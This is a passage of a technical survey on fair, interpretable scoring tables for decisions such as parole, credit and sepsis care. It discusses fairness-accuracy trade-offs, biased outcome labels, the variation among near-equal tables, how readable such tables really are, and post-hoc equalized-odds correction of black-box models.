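SLIM's largest gap in false positive rates between groups fell from 30 percentage points in training to 2.5 in the test. If women made up the same share of releases in 2019 as in the full data, the test set contained about 70 women, divided among four of the eight groups. One extra false alarm in one of these groups would typically change its rate by several points, so a gap of 2.5 is surprisingly small. It may have been calculated for broader groups than the eight intersections, and it is weak evidence that small groups were treated equally.

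A change in the mix of people can create a gap between groups even if the rule flags each subgroup at the same rate as before. In the earlier example, the hospital flagged 20% of younger women and older men but 60% of older women and younger men, which came to 40% of each sex. If three-quarters of both sexes were older, it would flag 50% of women and 30% of men.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trains classifiers whose behaviour stays stable as the groups' shares change. Developers need not know the future shares. But the method uses weighted mixtures of classifiers, so it does not directly produce a single table of points.

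An integer program can provide similar protection by limiting the difference between the highest and lowest rates among the intersections. With a limit of 5 points, no change in the age mix could push the gap between the sexes above 5 points, as long as the rate within each intersection stays the same.

Regular checks after deployment can catch other changes, but some take a long time. A prison service can immediately compare the shares flagged, but if it counts reoffending over five years, it has to wait that long to know the error rates.

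### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

A held-out check cannot reveal biased labels, because the held-out people's labels are biased in the same way. Suppose 50 of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, A and B, and a rule flags 80% of the reoffenders and 20% of those who do not reoffend in both groups. The police record 90% of the reoffending in group A but only 60% in group B, and the rule flags recorded and unrecorded reoffenders at the same rate.

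| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending on record | 45 | 30 |
| No reoffending on record | 55 | 70 |
| Flagged despite having no record | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 16 = 26 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 25% | 37% |

The second number in each sum counts people who reoffended but were not caught. The true false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but the records show a gap of 12 points. A program with a tolerance of 5 points would exclude this rule and return one that treats the groups differently. More data would reduce the random error in the measured gap but would not remove this bias.

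Singh and Castillo tried to improve the labels. They object to using new arrests as the outcome, as COMPAS does, because an arrest is not a conviction and arrest rates often differ between groups. A return to prison can also mislead, because some people go back for a crime they committed before their first sentence. Working with specialists in sentence enforcement, they turned the legal definition of reoffending into an algorithm. The specialists corrected random samples of its labels until they found no more mistakes. After that, the researchers checked the algorithm against existing labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015.

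This removes many clerical and legal errors, but the labels still count only offences that lead to prison. If the police or courts are more likely to catch or imprison one group for the same conduct, the program will treat that difference as a real difference in reoffending. Detecting this error requires outside evidence, such as surveys of offending that do not depend on police records.

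## How do accuracy, fairness and a short table trade off?

An integer program with a fixed fairness tolerance returns a single table. To find out how much a stricter tolerance would raise the error rate, a developer has to solve the program at several tolerances and plot the lowest error rate for each. Any table with a smaller fairness gap than one on this trade-off curve makes more errors.

An earlier example had four possible rules, with error rates of 20%, 23%, 24% and 26% and gaps of 10, 8, 6 and 0 points. They give this curve:

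| Tolerance in points | Lowest error rate | Extra error per point of gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | |
| 8 | 23% | 1.5 points |
| 6 | 24% | 0.5 points |
| 0 | 26% | 0.33 points |

The curve changes in steps, because tolerances of 6 and 7 points give the same rule. Here the first step loses the most accuracy, so a developer who tried only the 8-point tolerance would overestimate how much accuracy is lost by making the rule fairer.

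On the training data, loosening the tolerance can never raise the lowest error rate, because every rule that met the stricter limit also meets the looser one. If a series of runs shows a rise, the solver stopped too early at the looser tolerance and should start again from the table it found at the stricter one. Likewise, raising the limit on table length from five rows to ten can never raise the lowest error rate on the training data. Either change can still raise the error rate for people outside the training data.

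Statistical parity has a cost that no improvement in prediction can remove. If the groups' base rates differ, even a perfect predictor has to make mistakes to meet the tolerance, and its error rate must be at least

(difference in base rates − tolerance) × smaller group's share of all people.

In the made-up hospital, the base rates are 50% and 20% and the groups are equal in size, so limiting the gap in positive prediction rates to 5 points forces an error rate of at least 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal overall error have no such minimum, because a perfect predictor satisfies them. When the features don't predict the outcome perfectly, any of these criteria can still reduce accuracy considerably.

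### The price on income and credit data

Yang and colleagues compared men with women on two public data sets. The first records whether 2,000 Americans earn more than $50,000 a year, and the second has 3,000 records of good and bad credit risks in Germany. They set the tolerances in advance, at 5 points for income and 1 point for credit. The table compares their fair rules with ordinary SLIM on people held back from training, averaged over five random splits.

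| Data and criterion | Accuracy, SLIM | Accuracy, fair rule | Gap, SLIM | Gap, fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, equal opportunity | 79.3% | 79.3% | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Income, equal overall error | 79.3% | 78.8% | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Income, statistical parity | 79.3% | 75.9% | 39.6 | 7.8 |
| Credit, equal opportunity | 80.8% | 75.2% | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Credit, equal overall error | 80.8% | 80.0% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
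| Credit, statistical parity | 80.8% | 79.9% | 11.2 | 3.3 |

Requiring equal opportunity barely reduced accuracy on the income data. The remaining gap of 5 points may be mostly due to chance. Each test set had only 600 people, about 160 of them women, and in samples that small a rule with no true gap would typically show a gap of about 4 points.

Requiring statistical parity on the same data lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and narrowed the gap by about 32 points. Women were about 27% of the people, so narrowing the gap that much meant changing at least 9% of all decisions. Accuracy fell by less than 9 points because some of the changed decisions had been wrong.

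On the credit data the order is reversed, and parity lowers accuracy only a little while equal opportunity lowers it much more. The fair rule lost 5.5 points of accuracy to narrow a gap that was already under 5 points. Ridge regression, with no fairness constraint, reached 81.9% accuracy with a gap of about 3 points. A developer who saw both results might reasonably keep the ridge regression. The accuracy lost by imposing a fairness criterion therefore has to be measured on each data set.

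The credit figures may also overstate performance on new people, because some test records may be blends of customers in the training data. The original data cover 1,000 customers, and Yang and colleagues generated artificial records to balance good and bad risks, so at least two-thirds of the 3,000 records are artificial. Their description suggests that they split the data into training and test sets after generating these records.

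### What a combined score hides

Yang and colleagues show accuracy and fairness separately for their own sepsis rules only in charts. The tables that compare these rules with the established scores combine the two into a single number, accuracy minus a weight times the gap.

| Criterion | Weight | Best established score | Fair rule, any length | Fair rule, at most seven rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
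| Statistical parity | 5 | 67.6% (SAPS II) | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.2 | 72.0% (LODS) | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| Equal overall error | 5 | 63.9% (LODS) | 74.1% | 72.2% |

The fair rules have the highest combined score in every row, but their points were chosen to maximise it, and those of the established scores were not. The weights are also arbitrary. With a weight of 5, one point of gap cancels five points of accuracy. A rule that flags nobody is 66.6% accurate, because 33.4% of the patients died, and it has no gap in statistical parity, so its combined score is also 66.6%. This rule is useless, yet its combined score is higher than that of four of the five established scores and within 3 points of the fair rule's.

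The fair rule's 1.6-point lead over SAPS II on statistical parity equals a difference of only 0.3 points in the gap. Each test set had about 600 patients, few enough for chance alone to move the gap by several points. The fair rule's largest lead, 10 points over LODS on equal overall error, also depends on the weight given to the gap. LODS classifies about 74% of patients correctly and loses about 10 points for a gap of roughly 2.

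The equal opportunity result is more convincing. The combined score cannot exceed the accuracy, so the fair rule was at least 75.5% accurate and its seven-row version at least 74.7%. SAPS II, the most accurate of the established scores, reached 74.4% on the full data. In the charts, the fair rules score higher on both accuracy and fairness for all three criteria.

Even so, the comparison gave the new rules an advantage. They were trained on 70% of the same database, while SAPS II dates from 1993 and was developed from patients in 12 countries, and SIRS was never meant to predict death. Measuring how much accuracy is lost to fairness would require training ordinary SLIM on the same sepsis patients, which the published comparison doesn't include.

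The table shows that limiting the rule to seven rows lowered the combined score by 0.5, 0.8 and 1.8 points. But a row can contain more than one condition. For example, one row of the equal opportunity table gives 5 points to patients who are over 46 and have an arterial pH of 7.2 or less. That table's seven rows contain 20 conditions on ten different measurements, so a doctor has to look up more than seven values.

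### Varying the rows and the tolerance together

Rouzot and colleagues drew separate trade-off curves for tables with at most 3, 5 and 10 rows per class. For each limit, they tried up to 20 tolerances, from a strictest value of 1 percentage point to the gap of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, that they fitted without a fairness constraint.

The experiments used artificial data with three classes, wines graded good, medium or bad, and the customers in four segments. For the wines, colour stood in for the sensitive attribute. The row limits apply to each class separately, so with four customer segments a limit of 10 allows up to 40 rows, and even a limit of 3 allows up to 12.

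Very tight limits on the number of rows reduced accuracy considerably, even without a fairness constraint, but moderately short tables performed well. At reasonable lengths, the fair tables still classified well and had much smaller gaps in statistical parity than the support vector machine. Rouzot and colleagues report similar trends for the other criteria. They present the curves only as charts, so the exact trade-off at each step is hard to determine.

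Rouzot and colleagues' charts include a baseline rule that puts everyone in the largest class. This rule has no fairness gap, so a fair table is worth having only if it is more accurate. For the wine data, they average accuracy over the three classes, so the baseline scores one third. Without such a baseline, an accuracy of 45% on four customer segments is hard to judge.

### How much can equally accurate tables differ?

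A trade-off curve shows the fairest table at each error rate. Langlade and colleagues also looked for the least fair table, by finding the largest possible gap in each direction among tables within a loss limit. They drew five random training samples of 500 people from each of three datasets, which covered income, credit card default and reoffending.

Their loss limits of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% are percentages of the gap between the best rule's error rate and the error rate of always predicting the more common outcome. If these error rates are 15% and 25%, the gap is 50 errors among the 500 people, so the 20% limit allows ten extra errors and the 5% limit allows two. The 1% limit allows none, because it allows an extra error only if the best rule makes at least 100 fewer errors than the constant prediction.

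The table gives the range of statistical parity gaps for credit card default, in percentage points. A negative gap means that the rule predicts default more often for women than for men. Standard deviations across the five samples are in brackets. The cut-off counts as one of the coefficients.

| Loss limit | 15 coefficients, lowest | 15 coefficients, highest | 9 coefficients, lowest | 9 coefficients, highest |
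|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16.0 (6.0) | 5.9 (9.9) | No such table | No such table |
| 5% | −18.5 (6.2) | 7.7 (9.4) | −9.8 (6.8) | −1.7 (11.0) |
| 10% | −21.5 (5.7) | 12.0 (7.7) | −12.4 (6.3) | −0.9 (10.8) |
| 20% | −23.6 (4.8) | 13.7 (7.2) | −17.6 (6.7) | 5.3 (5.7) |

With 15 coefficients, tables with nearly the best accuracy differ by about 22 points in how they treat women relative to men. A developer who optimizes only for accuracy gets an essentially arbitrary one of these tables. Shortening the table to nine coefficients removes many of the options at both ends of this range.

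One of the tables within the 20% limit shows how a gap can arise. It gives 5 points for each of two indicators of late payment and 2 points for a third. University education, a high payment amount and being a woman add 2 points each, and the table predicts default above 10 points. A man with only the two 5-point indicators has 10 points, so the table predicts that he will pay. A woman with the same record has 12, so it predicts that she will default. The program could use sex as a feature. If the law forbade this, the achievable range would probably be narrower.

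The claim that disparity against women is "certifiably inevitable" with nine coefficients rests on the average of −0.9 points in the 10% row. The standard deviation over five samples is 10.8 points, so a 95% confidence interval for this average runs from about −14 to 12 points. A typical sample could therefore still allow tables that clearly favour women.

Other entries are more reliable, such as the lowest gap with 15 coefficients and the 1% limit. Its interval runs from about −23 to −9 points, so accurate tables that predict default more often for women are easy to find. The interval for the highest gap runs from about −6 to 18 points, so it is unclear whether equally accurate tables usually exist with a gap in the other direction.

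On the COMPAS reoffending data, brevity had a stronger effect. Tables within the 1% limit needed at least 14 coefficients, while the 20% limit allowed tables with five. Among those five-coefficient tables, the smallest gap averaged 18.7 points, with Black defendants predicted to reoffend more often than everyone else. In Chouldechova's analysis of the same county, the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants differed by 12 points. The comparison groups differ slightly, but even the most equal of these short tables seem to have exaggerated the difference in reoffending rates.

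In the income data, the result depends on the fairness criterion. Within the 20% limit, every table with fewer than 20 coefficients predicted high incomes more often for men, on average across the samples. Under equal opportunity, some tables of every length favoured women. Langlade and colleagues explain that equal opportunity considers only people who actually have high incomes, so it conflicts less with accuracy.

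The tests were repeated with decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees but allow branches to rejoin. For credit default, diagrams with only four decision points had gaps from −27.2 to 18.1 points at the 1% limit. On the COMPAS data at the 20% limit, diagrams could reverse the gap, predicting reoffending 34 points less often for Black defendants. The 18.7-point minimum therefore comes from the five-coefficient tables, not the data. However, the diagrams are harder to read because each decision point is a weighted sum of features.

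### Does simplicity itself create inequity?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, give a theoretical reason to worry about short models. A simple model treats people alike if they differ only in features it leaves out. Suppose a short table gives the same total to 200 applicants for 100 places on a training course. An omitted feature would divide them into strong applicants, 80% of whom would pass, and weak applicants, 40% of whom would.

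| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 75 | 25 |
| Group 2 | 25 | 75 |

The college could fill the places in several ways.

| Method | Places for group 2 | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots among all 200 | 50 | 60 |
| Take everyone in group 1 | 0 | 70 |
| Take everyone who is strong | 25 | 80 |
| Reserve 55 places for group 2 and take the strongest in each group | 55 | 68 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every simple model of the kind they study, some more complex rule selects stronger candidates and more people from the disadvantaged group. Here the last method does better than random selection on both measures.

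Their second result explains the method in the second row. Once the college knows whether an applicant is strong, the applicant's group adds no information. If a simpler model leaves out applicants' strength, the college has an incentive to reject people for being in group 2, because 70% of group 1 would pass compared with 50% of group 2.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- People with identical features have the same prospects, whatever their group.
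- The better a set of features predicts success, the larger the advantaged group's share of the people who have it.
- The true success rates are known, so a more complex model cannot overfit.
- The number of places is fixed, and equity means the disadvantaged group's share of them.

The first assumption fails if the same symptoms indicate different risks in men and women. The third fails for any table fitted to a few hundred people, because extra rows may capture noise. The fourth rules out criteria such as equal opportunity, which allow for differences in the groups' base rates.

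The theorem also doesn't imply that a longer table is fairer. In the example, adding the omitted feature and taking the strongest applicants raises the number of passes to 80 but halves group 2's places. On average, each strong applicant who replaces a weak one adds 0.4 passes and takes half a place from group 2. This trade-off applies to any rule that ignores group membership, so here only a rule that uses group membership can increase both passes and group 2's places. Where the law forbids such a rule, that improvement may not be possible.

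The argument gives developers who use integer programming a reason to solve for several table lengths, with the same tolerance each time. If extra rows make the rule more accurate on held-out people without widening the gap, the limit on length was reducing accuracy. The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists under its assumptions, but it doesn't establish how much better that rule is or whether it can be written as a table of points.

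### Trees, rule sets and scorecards

In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) used integer programming to fit decision trees, another type of readable model, with fairness constraints. With the same limit on the fairness gap, their trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate on new people than the best complex models, but they came close to full parity much more consistently.

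*Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for fitting rule sets, which flag anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. An example rule set for predicting reoffending has two rules, one of which flags people aged 45 or over with at least 20 prior offences. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are over a billion possible rules, too many to list in a program. The method therefore starts with a few rules and uses a second program to search for new ones that would improve the result.

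When Lawless and colleagues compared their rule sets with three other methods without fairness constraints, theirs offered the best combinations of accuracy and simplicity on 8 of 16 data sets. On three data sets with limits on equal opportunity or equalized odds, their rule sets met stricter limits than other fair and readable models, with what they call a modest loss of accuracy. They gave each run five minutes, whereas an earlier program for fair trees needed several hours.

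Part of this speed comes from replacing the number of errors with a quantity that is easier to minimise, in which a false alarm counts once for every rule the person meets. Lawless and colleagues proved that minimising this substitute can lead to far more errors than necessary. Suppose 20 patients are in danger and each meets a different rule, while two safe patients meet all 20 rules. Using every rule makes only two errors, but they count as 40 under the substitute. Using no rules misses all 20 patients in danger but counts as only 20, so minimising the substitute selects the empty rule set. In Lawless and colleagues' tests, the substitute did about as well as the true error count. Still, a trade-off curve drawn with it may overstate how much accuracy is lost by making the rule set fairer or shorter.

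Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, draw a trade-off curve for credit scorecards with a measure that lenders already use to select features. Information value compares how two groups are spread across the bands of a score. For each band, it multiplies the difference between the groups' shares by the natural logarithm of their ratio, and it adds up the results. If the bands are "flagged" and "not flagged", the made-up hospital has an information value of

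(0.50 − 0.27) × ln(0.50 / 0.27) + (0.50 − 0.73) × ln(0.50 / 0.73) = 0.23.

Sudjianto and Burakov maximise the information value between borrowers who repay and borrowers who default, while limiting the information value between demographic groups. They tried nine limits from 0.1 to 3.0 on 20,000 artificial loan records with a default rate of about 15%. The first improvements in fairness reduced accuracy only a little, but the last ones reduced it a great deal. In the four-rule example, by contrast, the first step reduced accuracy the most.

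Sudjianto and Burakov expect most lenders to choose a limit between 0.5 and 2.0. If a lender approves half of one group, a limit of 0.5 lets it approve as few as 18% of the other, while the four-fifths rule would require at least 40%. Even the strictest limit they tried, 0.1, would allow 34%. The scorecards may be fairer than the limits require. Sudjianto and Burakov also plot the ratio between the groups' approval rates, which a lender can check directly.

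The paper describes its method as mixed-integer programming, but the printed program has no whole-number variables, so it does not restrict the weights to whole-number points. Its objective can also have several local peaks, so a solver may stop at a scorecard that is not the best one. The paper's curve therefore shows achievable trade-offs on these artificial data, but a more thorough search might find better ones.

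## What does a fair scoring rule let people see and check?

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines a model as simulatable if a person can inspect all of it and work out its output by hand. Short scoring tables easily meet this definition. But someone who can add up the points may still not know what they mean, or whether the rule treats groups fairly.

### Reading two tables closely

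In the credit table by Langlade and colleagues, being a woman adds 2 points towards predicted default. Anyone can see this, and a careful reader can also work out when it changes the decision. The other five rows are yes-or-no features, two worth 5 points and three worth 2, so there are 32 possible records. The table predicts default above 10 points, so the 2 points for being a woman change the decision for the seven records that otherwise score 9 or 10. These are the earlier example with only the two 5-point features, and the six records with one 5-point feature and two 2-point features.

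A reader can find this without data, but needs data to measure its overall effect, which depends on how many people have each record. On the training data, the table predicted default 4.6 percentage points more often for women. Deleting the row might not close this gap, since the other features may also be more common in one sex.

The seven-row sepsis table by Yang and colleagues is harder to read. They chose seven rows because the psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can handle about seven items at once. But each row combines two or three conditions that must all hold, so the table has 20 conditions in total. Three rows involve arterial pH, which is normally between 7.35 and 7.45. A lower value means the blood is too acidic, which is a bad sign.

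| Conditions | Points |
|---|---|
| pH at most 7.2, age over 46 | 5 |
| pH at most 7.2, bilirubin at most 2.3, inhaled oxygen at most 85% | −1 |
| pH above 7.1, sodium above 130, inhaled oxygen at most 80% | −2 |

For a patient who meets the conditions on bilirubin, sodium and oxygen, the three rows add up as follows.

| Arterial pH | Aged 46 or under | Over 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.25 | −2 | −2 |
| 7.15 | −3 | 2 |
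| 7.05 | −1 | 4 |

When a younger patient's pH falls from 7.25 to 7.15, the score falls too, as if the patient were recovering. The −1 may partly correct for the 5 points in the first row, but it also applies to younger patients, who never get those points.

Only two of the table's seven rows add points, and one of them requires an age over 46. The table can therefore predict death for a patient aged 46 or younger only if all three conditions in the other row hold: low albumin, more than 75% inhaled oxygen and a score of at most 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. Doctors could judge whether this restriction makes sense, but they would first have to work it out from the rows.

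Vidal and Ferry explain that scoring systems are easy to understand partly because each feature contributes its points regardless of the others. Rows with several conditions lack this advantage, so the number of rows is a weak measure of simplicity. The program could instead limit the number of measurements, using a yes-or-no variable for each measurement as SLIM does for each row. Another constraint could forbid negative points for any row that requires a low pH.

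### What is missing from the table

The table shows which features count, how a total is calculated and what would change it. It leaves out some facts that matter for fairness: whether a feature is a proxy for the sensitive attribute, how large a gap between groups the developers allowed and which other tables they rejected.

Proxies are hard to spot even when the feature is visible. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to judge whether borrowers would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each borrower's sex, while others saw the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Some also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, which is similar to seeing the points in a table.

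Seeing the contributions helped people notice the bias when it came from sex, but not when it came from the university. In both cases, it also made them more likely to accept the biased predictions. Telling people about the bias and about the link between universities and sex worked better. They recognised the unfairness more often and predicted repayment for more women.

### Points that do not describe risk

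When a scoring rule is built under a fairness constraint, its points may not measure risk, though people tend to read them that way. Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers from each of two groups.

| Paid late before | Lives in a city | Group 1 | Group 2 | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 30 | 30 | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 30 | 80% |
| No | No | 50 | 10 | 20% |
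| No | Yes | 10 | 30 | 20% |

The most accurate table gives 1 point for a late payment and flags totals above 0. It makes 40 errors and flags 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 2. If the lender limits the gap between the groups' rates to 5 percentage points, the most accurate table also subtracts 1 point for living in a city. It flags 30% of each group and makes 64 errors.

City residents default exactly as often as everyone else, although a reader would naturally conclude from the rule that they are safer borrowers. The solver subtracts a point for living in a city because 60% of group 2 do, compared with 20% of group 1. If the lender turns down a late payer from the countryside, "you do not live in a city" correctly describes the rule but is no evidence about that person's risk. The adjustment also helps the ten late payers in group 1 who live in a city and does nothing for the 30 in group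 2 who don't.

Rounding can distort points too. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) fits an equation that predicts fraud and converts it into a table of points. In the equation, sex changes the score by only about 7%. The conversion gives 5 points to the strongest feature and fewer to weaker ones, but never less than 1, so sex gets 1 point. The other rows give 5 points if many users share the internet address, 2 if many share the device and 1 for a low purchase value. The table flags totals of at least 8. Someone who meets the first two conditions and makes an expensive purchase scores 7 or 8 depending on their sex, so sex alone determines whether they are flagged.

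### Many rules, many reasons

The choice between equally good tables can also affect the decision and the reasons for it. Singh and Castillo collected 78 FairSLIM tables with similar error rates and similar gaps between groups, and applied them to the 1,881 people released from Catalan prisons in 2019. Two tables picked at random gave a random person the same prediction 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78.

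Agreement could have been much lower. If r of the 78 tables are wrong about a person, r × (78 − r) pairs of tables disagree about that person. Singh and Castillo used this to prove a lower bound on average agreement. Agreement falls to that bound when the tables' errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. SLIM misclassified about 35% of the people released in 2019, and for 78 tables with that error rate, the bound is 54%. The real tables agreed more because they mostly made mistakes about the same people.

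The disagreement was concentrated among the remaining 30%, or more than 560 people, most of them close to the cut-off. Two tables picked at random agreed about these people only about 70% of the time. The 78 tables are a small selection from a much larger set of near-optimal tables, so other equally accurate tables might disagree more.

Although the predictions were similar, the points varied widely. Some of this variation may only be a difference in scale, which doesn't affect decisions. But if one table flags a man mainly for his criminal record and another mainly for his lack of education, an official could give him either of two explanations for the same decision. Each explanation would correctly describe its table, but neither would be good evidence of why he in particular might reoffend, because the choice of table was partly arbitrary.

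This is especially awkward for a prisoner who wants to lower his score. The constraints prevent progress in education from raising the score, but that progress may lower it a lot in one table and not at all in another. If the prison service refits its table between two assessments, his progress may no longer count. Singh and Castillo also warn against using risk scores to plan rehabilitation, because predicting who will reoffend is different from finding out which programmes prevent reoffending.

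Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score from any table in the pool. The prison service would then flag someone only if all 78 tables did, which is a much stronger reason than a flag from one table. In their test, this reduced the false positive rate from 43% under SLIM to 28%, but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. Accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, but a rule that flagged nobody would have been just as accurate, because 71% of those released did not reoffend. The policy mainly exchanges false positives for false negatives, which they defend on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

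### Do people use readable models better?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and people saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. Every version made the same predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

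People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this price than people who saw only the prediction.

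The likely explanation is information overload. In the fourth experiment, the difference between the two presentations almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out unusual apartments. People who saw the coefficients also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone made an estimate before seeing the model. A hospital could apply this by asking doctors for their own judgement before they add up the points.

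A more recent experiment with similar results, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), tested AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Breaking the advice into parts or adding explanations changed how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished correct from incorrect advice. Predicting a model's decisions is also an imperfect test of understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), some participants predicted an AI's decisions accurately but described its rule incorrectly.

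These experiments did not test scoring tables used by professionals. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a closer test, a randomised trial in a Wisconsin court. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on criminal history and age, recommended whether to require cash bail, and the judge saw the recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of the cases where the judge had not seen it and 25% of the cases where the judge had. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and following them automatically would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often.

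The trial tested the effect of advice from a score, so it doesn't show whether studying how the points arise would have helped the judge. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, concludes that such tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

The most readable format may depend on the reader. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people four versions of the same models. With every format, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a feature affected the prediction. When choosing a version for practical use, AI researchers picked a point-based one 72% of the time. People who worked in finance or risk did so 29% of the time and more often preferred a sentence listing which features should be high or low. The sample was small, and the study measured preferences rather than decisions.

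### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, one of the developers of SLIM, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Such an explanation is a second, simpler model. Unless it matches the black box in every case, in which case it could replace the black box, it will sometimes misrepresent how a decision was made. Langlade and colleagues add that people can manipulate these explanations. A scoring table avoids this problem because people can read the same rule that is used to make the decision.

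One objection is that readable models have not made people better at catching errors. This is serious if the safeguard is supposed to be a busy doctor or judge. It is weaker if the safeguard is an auditor, who can take an afternoon to work through all 32 records in the credit table. The experiments above did not test auditors.

Another reply, from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, accepts that simple models may be easier to audit but argues that leaving features out can hurt disadvantaged groups. People can't see the effect of an omitted feature by inspecting the scoring table. As evidence of the harm, Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks increased after the laws took effect, possibly because employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

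People can measure gaps between groups by counting a model's decisions, even if they don't understand the model. A readable rule is more useful for finding where a gap comes from and for checking whether a particular person's points were added up correctly.

### What to publish beside the table

Developers could publish a few figures for each row. For the made-up lender, they might look like this.

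| | Late payment | Lives in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 1 | −1 |
| Points without the fairness limit | 1 | 0 |
| Default rate with the feature | 80% | 50% |
| Default rate without the feature | 20% | 50% |
| Share of group 1 with the feature | 40% | 20% |
| Share of group 2 with the feature | 60% | 60% |

The second column shows that the −1 is a fairness adjustment and that living in a city is a proxy for group membership. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that readers need this information because they may not recognise a proxy on their own.

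Some other information applies to the whole table:

- **Fairness.** The criterion, the tolerance and the gap among held-out people, with its margin of error.
- **Alternatives.** A few near-equal tables, and the share of people whose decision depends on which one the developers chose. People near the cut-off should be able to find out whether they are among them.
- **Complexity.** The number of different measurements a user has to look up, as well as the number of rows.
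- **Unusual cases.** Combinations of features that were rare in the training data, so that users know when to be suspicious of the total.

The developers should also report how the intended users performed with the table, including whether they noticed its mistakes. Singh and Castillo have not yet done this for their own tables, but they call for a test of whether prison staff understand the scores and make more accurate decisions with them.

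## How are black-box models corrected after training?

Buyers of commercial software often cannot retrain it with a fairness constraint. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes colleges that buy systems for predicting which students will fail to finish their programmes. The contracts generally forbid the colleges to inspect or change the model, so they can do little except adjust its predictions.

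*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the standard way to make such adjustments. The method needs a sample of people whose prediction, group and true outcome are known, but none of their other features. For a yes-or-no model and two groups, the sample can be summarized in eight counts. Once the correction is set, each new decision depends only on the model's prediction and the person's group.

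### Correcting yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a black-box model flags patients for urgent treatment, with these results for two groups of 150.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In danger and flagged | 60 | 45 |
| In danger but missed | 15 | 30 |
| Not in danger but flagged | 15 | 15 |
| Not in danger and not flagged | 60 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |

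We can draw each group as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. If the hospital knows only the model's answer and the patient's group, it can use four simple policies for each group.

| Policy | Point for group A | Point for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
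| Follow the model | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.6) |
| Do the opposite of the model | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Flag everyone | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The hospital can reach every point in the four-sided figure with these corners, and no point outside it, by choosing among these policies at random for each patient. A point that both groups can reach must lie in both groups' figures. Here B's figure lies entirely inside A's, so the common points are those in B's figure.

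A linear program finds the best point in the overlap. It has two variables per group: p, the probability of flagging a patient the model flags, and q, the probability of flagging a patient it does not. For group A,

false positive rate = 0.2p + 0.8q

true positive rate = 0.8p + 0.2q.

The equations for group B are the same but use its own rates. The program minimises the expected number of errors while keeping each rate equal across the groups. The four variables are probabilities, which need not be whole numbers, so a solver takes almost no time.

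The solution leaves group B unchanged and moves group A to B's point. Setting A's rates to 0.2 and 0.6 gives p = 11/15 and q = 1/15. For each patient in group A, the hospital can keep the model's answer with probability 2/3, say yes regardless with probability 1/15 and say no regardless with probability 4/15.

On average, 16 of the 60 endangered patients the model flagged in group A lose their flag, and one of the 15 it missed gains one, so 45 are now flagged. Four false alarms disappear and four new ones appear. Errors in group A rise from 30 to 45, while group B still has 45.

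The correction makes the groups equal only by making predictions for group A worse. Nobody in group B benefits, because the model's yes-or-no output does not contain the information needed to find the other at-risk patients in B. No adjustment to that output can raise B's true positive rate while keeping its false positive rate the same.

The best common point depends on how bad each kind of error is. B's point is best if a false alarm is between half and three times as bad as a missed patient. If false alarms are worse than that, the program flags nobody, and if they are less bad, it flags everyone.

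Weaker requirements do less damage. In this example, the best corrections for the two described below cancel some of A's flags at random and add none.

| Requirement | A's true positive rate | A's false positive rate | A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
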